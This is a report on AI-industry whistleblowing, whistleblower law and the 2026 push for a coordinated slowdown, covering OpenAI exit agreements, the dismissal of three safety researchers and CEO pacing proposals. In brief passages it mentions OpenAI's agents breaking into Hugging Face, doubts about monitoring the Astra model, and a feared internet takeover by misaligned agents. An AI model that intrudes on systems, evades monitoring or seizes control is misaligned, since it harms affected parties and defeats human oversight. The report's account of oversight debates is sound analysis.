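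A signature doesn't prove that Altman read page 51 of a long legal document. Even if he had, the clause mentions only a release of claims, so he might not have learned from it that OpenAI was using the release to ban criticism. But his denial was about the cancellation of equity, which the clause does provide for. At best, he approved a severe power over his own staff without noticing it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and his part in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, made the declaration in support of a brief in Musk's lawsuit.

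### The reversal and its exceptions

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kwon apologized for the distress the papers had caused.

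In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception for mutual agreements may have covered some of those with the most to tell. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised concerns about former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI for governments, including Paul Christiano, then at the US AI Safety Institute. Because people still under a secret agreement couldn't reveal it, the post asked anyone free to criticize OpenAI to say so publicly, which would let readers notice who stayed silent.

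OpenAI also controlled who could sell their equity. Because it was a private company, employees mostly had to wait for a tender offer, and the equity agreement let the company's manager decide who could take part. Piper reported that OpenAI had told one person who refused to sign that he would be excluded from future offers. The company could therefore have kept much of its leverage without cancelling any units. OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

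### Hinton and the right to warn

Some people avoid these difficulties by leaving before they speak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after about a decade. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was 75 and famous, so he could afford to give up his salary and reporters would still call him. A junior researcher who resigns may lose both an income and an audience, and anyone who leaves can no longer see the newest models.

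In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton endorsed the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted. The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
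- Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- Let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request two weeks earlier. The fourth request was the hardest to accept, because the employee who published a secret would also be the one who decided that the other channels had failed. To limit this problem, the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

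OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to an anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google declined to comment. Neither company publicly accepted the four requests. The letter described no particular incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little the signatories had revealed. Their continuing duty of confidentiality may explain the lack of detail, which left readers to take the seriousness of the danger largely on trust.

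### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws were little use to the signatories, because the risks they feared weren't illegal.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly closed this gap. A protected employee no longer has to show that anyone broke a law. The employee only needs reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

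The law also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself. The act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which were previously only promises, so an employee who thinks OpenAI has ignored its Preparedness Framework can now report a breach of law.

An employee who claims retaliation must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have imposed the punishment anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights, but thought the whistleblower provisions were inadequate overall.

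The act has several important gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident has to rely on California's older law about reporting violations. A California Legislature analysis records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections.
- It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to a reporter or an outside auditor.
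- Some serious complaints are too general to qualify. "This company isn't ready for AGI" describes no specific danger, and starving a safety team of compute may break no law.
- Reports are exempt from California's public records law. A warning could reach the attorney general without the public ever hearing of it, although the attorney general must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027.

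Federal law offers less protection. In August 2026 the AI whistleblower bills in Congress were still proposals. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Existing federal law does protect employees who report securities fraud at listed companies, which now include Anthropic. It would cover an employee who reported that the company had misled investors about safety, but not one who reported a reckless plan that the company had honestly disclosed to investors.

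### Dismissals with two explanations

Even a good law is hard to use when the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking information. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, the document he shared contained nothing confidential, and the company told him it wouldn't have fired him if he hadn't sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the firing was unrelated to her objections.

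The most recent case is the dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, which became public on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the material had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organization (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On October 9 the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns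 or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers had published a four-page reply the day before, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied doing anything improper with METR or being the source of a news article about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They feared the company might use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or limiting what auditors could see.

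*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the separate accounts that each also posted. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and IT never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

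OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the July incident. Korbak and Wang say they heard different reasons, which could mean that an investigation uncovered several unrelated violations, or that managers decided to remove three people and then looked for grounds. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence. It would help to know exactly what the three shared, what OpenAI had authorized METR to receive, and whether other employees had done the same without punishment.

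California's new law might give the researchers only limited protection. It covers reports made to certain recipients, and METR isn't one of them, so anything Korbak told its auditors probably wouldn't be protected. Concerns that the researchers raised with managers might be, if those concerns were serious and specific enough.

### Warnings and secrets

AI companies should keep some information secret. Details of an unpatched security flaw could help an attacker, and a precise account of how a model evades monitoring might help someone build a model that evades it better. Companies also need their staff to argue frankly. Staff who expect newspapers to publish their messages will write fewer of them, and managers will invite fewer people to meetings about a delay.

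None of this justified the lifetime ban on criticism in OpenAI's old exit agreements. The ban mostly protected the company's reputation. Someone can call a company's leaders reckless without revealing anything that would help a hacker, and confidentiality rules already covered information that would.

The October dismissals are a harder case because OpenAI's charge concerned sensitive information. If the charge is true, the company had a legitimate reason to act, even against people with good motives. But unexplained dismissals can damage frank debate as much as leaks do. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and those colleagues cannot know which conversations could now get them dismissed.

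The risk is especially high for staff who work with auditors. An auditor who sees only what executives have approved will struggle to find a problem the executives would rather hide, so someone inside has to answer unexpected questions. A company could reduce the risk to its technical contact by agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, what that person may share and who will quickly settle doubtful cases. If OpenAI and METR had such an agreement, publishing the relevant part would show whether Korbak broke it. If they didn't, he had to guess what he was allowed to share.

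## Turning an internal split into a call for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked governments and companies to prepare for a joint slowdown, a delay that several developers accept together, by agreement or by law. Employees who warn the public about their own company usually put its executives on the defensive, but this was a request the executives could sign too.

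Both sides of an internal split can support a joint slowdown. Suppose some people at a company want to stop the next training run, and others object that a less careful rival would take the lead. If the first group accepts that objection, it loses its main reason for asking the company to stop alone. The second group, if it believes its own objection, shouldn't mind a limit that also binds the rival, so the two groups can campaign for that limit together.

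A call for a joint slowdown lets cautious staff stay without being inconsistent and lets executives justify their work without denying the danger. But the two sides still haven't agreed how much slower to go, who should check compliance, or what the company should do if the limit never comes. In the meantime the company keeps building, as the build-now side wanted, and the waiting side has only a promise that depends on other people. An executive who offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until they do. The offer means little by the standard of Toner's paper on costly signals unless the company also gives up something significant before its rivals move.

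### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June, Anthropic called for laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

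A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In the reasoning Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make models improve faster than people can understand or control them. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

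The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained that the signatories wanted the industry to be able to slow down if it had to. They didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, so a researcher who wanted to slow down immediately and an executive who hoped never to do so could both sign. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with each other.

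*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and stood at 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Sutskever, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

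About three-quarters of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier" gave their names. Two years earlier, all four people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously. Some of the greater openness may reflect a change in the companies, but "Pacing the Frontier" was also much safer to sign because it accused no employer of anything and a chief executive signed it too.

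### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, who wanted more than the option of slowing down later, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and announced that he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

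Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to develop AI this powerful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

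Hubinger kept his job, which Stanciuc interprets as accepting the race argument that Coxon had rejected. The two men seem to agree about most of the facts and mainly disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside an AI company. Hubinger can still influence how Anthropic trains its models. Coxon gave up that influence, but unlike the founders of Anthropic and SSI, he didn't start another competitor. News of his resignation quickly reached people who had never heard of alignment, and within days members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

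### What the four leaders said on September 12

On the Saturday after Coxon's resignation, the leaders of four rival laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. They agreed on a direction, but each man had a different idea of what to do:

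| Leader | What he said that day | What he or his company had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies must slow the rate at which models improve | Independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Competitors review each other's new models for a week or two |
| Altman | He agreed on pacing, and OpenAI would admit evaluators too | National safety requirements and shared measures of progress toward self-improving AI |
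| Hassabis | The direction was right, but the details needed work | A standards body, probably funded by the industry, to test models |

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He had also seen from the break-in at Hugging Face what a group of misaligned agents might do, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, which was still far from a pause, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

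The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They matter to the rest of his plan because no company will keep to a shared limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever other companies did.

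Altman also ruled out stopping. He said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures take time and money. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects his remarks and the other leaders' earlier proposals. Altman had just said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale had a real cost, but OpenAI could do it without delaying a training run.

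Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but Berkowitz wrote that he had stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown. He doubted that government officials understood AI well enough to judge a model, and thought competitors had "an incentive to keep the others honest". They also have an incentive to find fault with a rival's product, so someone neutral would have to settle disputes. Hassabis modeled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. He thought it would need industry funding to hire good people and pay for large-scale testing, though this would make it depend on the companies it was judging.

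Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, liked the idea of evaluators and welcomed "deliberate pacing", but he didn't want a handful of organizations to control it. Two other executives opposed the whole idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that every laboratory already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to go only as fast as it safely could, partly because it would be liable for any harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the laboratories buy, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but it is a much weaker restraint when the damage could be more than any company could pay for.

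Amodei also ranked the possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026):

1. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

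He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could speed up its AI research inside an ordinary-looking data center.

### How researchers gained influence

The executives had reasons besides fear of AI to take their staff seriously. Very few people can do the most advanced research, and in 2025 competition for them pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that an OpenAI investor said chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

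OpenAI's staff had used the same kind of leverage in November 2023, when their threat to leave brought Altman back. In 2026 some of them used it to change the company's politics. After some researchers publicly criticized a political group that promotes AI, Greg Brockman dropped his plan to give the group another $25 million. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent-audit bill in California.

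It's hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI said its policies followed from what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also reacting to public anger and recent safety incidents. Some regulation looked inevitable, and a company might prefer to help write it. OpenAI also dismissed three researchers in October, which suggested that its tolerance had limits.

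Some officials in Washington disliked the result, complaining that AI companies opposed a proposal at one point and supported it at another. A person close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is understandable, since a government can't easily negotiate with a company whose position may change when its scientists object. But internal debate is useless if it can never change a company's position, and a slowdown that its best researchers rejected might not last long.

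### The November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, outlining a law for frontier companies with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

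The speed limit was the most specific new idea. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would apply to a company's internal use of a new model, which rules about releases don't cover. That month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

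Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which it called an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, described the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace. Amodei said the wait might grow, and that even a short one would stop a new model from immediately working on its successor. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

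OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit the same month. Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to show that their safeguards work before each step up. A waiting period is easy to check because it ends on a set date, but it ends whether or not researchers have learned anything. OpenAI's limit depends on showing that the safeguards work, so it could last much longer, or hardly any time if the people judging them are easily satisfied. A law could set a minimum wait and also require evidence at the end of it that the safeguards work.

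### How much time a waiting period buys

In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but his waiting period would probably provide much less. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days.

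The effect is small because the company continues its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model makes research 50% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. If it builds six more models before reaching superintelligence, it loses 120 days in total. With 14-day waits, the total is about 28 days.

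Critics have drawn harsh conclusions from such figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and he wanted the driver to stop the car.

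Besides adding delay, the 60 days could give evaluators time to examine a model before it has any influence on its successor, and they might find a fault that justifies a longer halt. Amodei also proposed the wait alongside other measures and called Anthropic's version a "first small step". But if the aim is a delay of a year or two, most of it will have to come from other parts of the plan.

### Whether the leaders want protection from competition

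David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had said in September that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies wanted to secure their position and block newcomers.

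The accusation fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a large company relatively little, but a small rival might struggle to afford them. The waiting period mostly burdens whoever has the strongest model. Amodei also opposed letting federal law replace stronger state laws in most areas, and said that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to make things easier for itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. On open source, Anthropic had said that summer that it had never advocated banning models whose weights anyone can download.

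These replies don't fully answer Karpf, who objected in September to letting the leading company set the pace of the race. A rule can be good for the public and still help the leader, since everyone behind would have to slow down too. Lawmakers could accept the idea of a waiting period and let people without shares in the companies write the details.

### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown also raises a legal problem. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a deal to improve models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety.

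On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The September 12 statements look like fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because none of the four men named a speed, a date or a model to hold back. But the lawsuit gives the companies a reason to stay vague, since a precise shared commitment would be easier to enforce but also easier to attack in court.

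Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may share test results and incident details but may not agree on launch dates or prices. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with their rivals.

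### China

A law passed in Washington wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Sacks and others argued in September that an American slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei partly agreed. He said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, and that if they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

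The size of the American lead limits Amodei's plan. If the lead is about six months, as the comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested, American companies can't take an extra year or two without losing it. Amodei therefore wanted to stop selling China the most advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead, while also seeking an agreement with the Chinese government. Mowshowitz agreed that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The two policies may conflict, though, because China has less reason to accept limits on the pace of AI development from a country that is trying to keep it behind.

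### Why not slow down now

Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He wanted to expose the companies, but people who want to stop AI have made almost the same demand. ABC News pointed out that in theory the leading companies could train their next models more slowly at any time.

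The companies again answer with the race argument. It's a reasonable objection to slowing down a lot alone, but not to slowing down a little, as Anthropic's six-week delay showed. A modest delay by one company also tests whether others will follow, which is more informative than more public statements. Anthropic chose 14 days when its chief executive recommended at least 60 for everyone, so critics can reasonably ask what it would have lost by waiting the other 46.

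### What had changed by December 2026

The sequence of statements did produce some action, mostly by individual companies:

- Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR and began working with evaluators inside the company.
- OpenAI promised similar access, but by October 1 it had dismissed its technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face incident.
- Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait, postponed its next training run and delayed the full internal use of one frontier model.
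- OpenAI paused some training and withheld a model, though it attributed these decisions to its own incidents and test results.
- The White House issued an accord that encouraged companies to admit evaluators, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

No common speed limit existed, and Congress hadn't passed the law that Amodei wanted. In September, President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next model in January but said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
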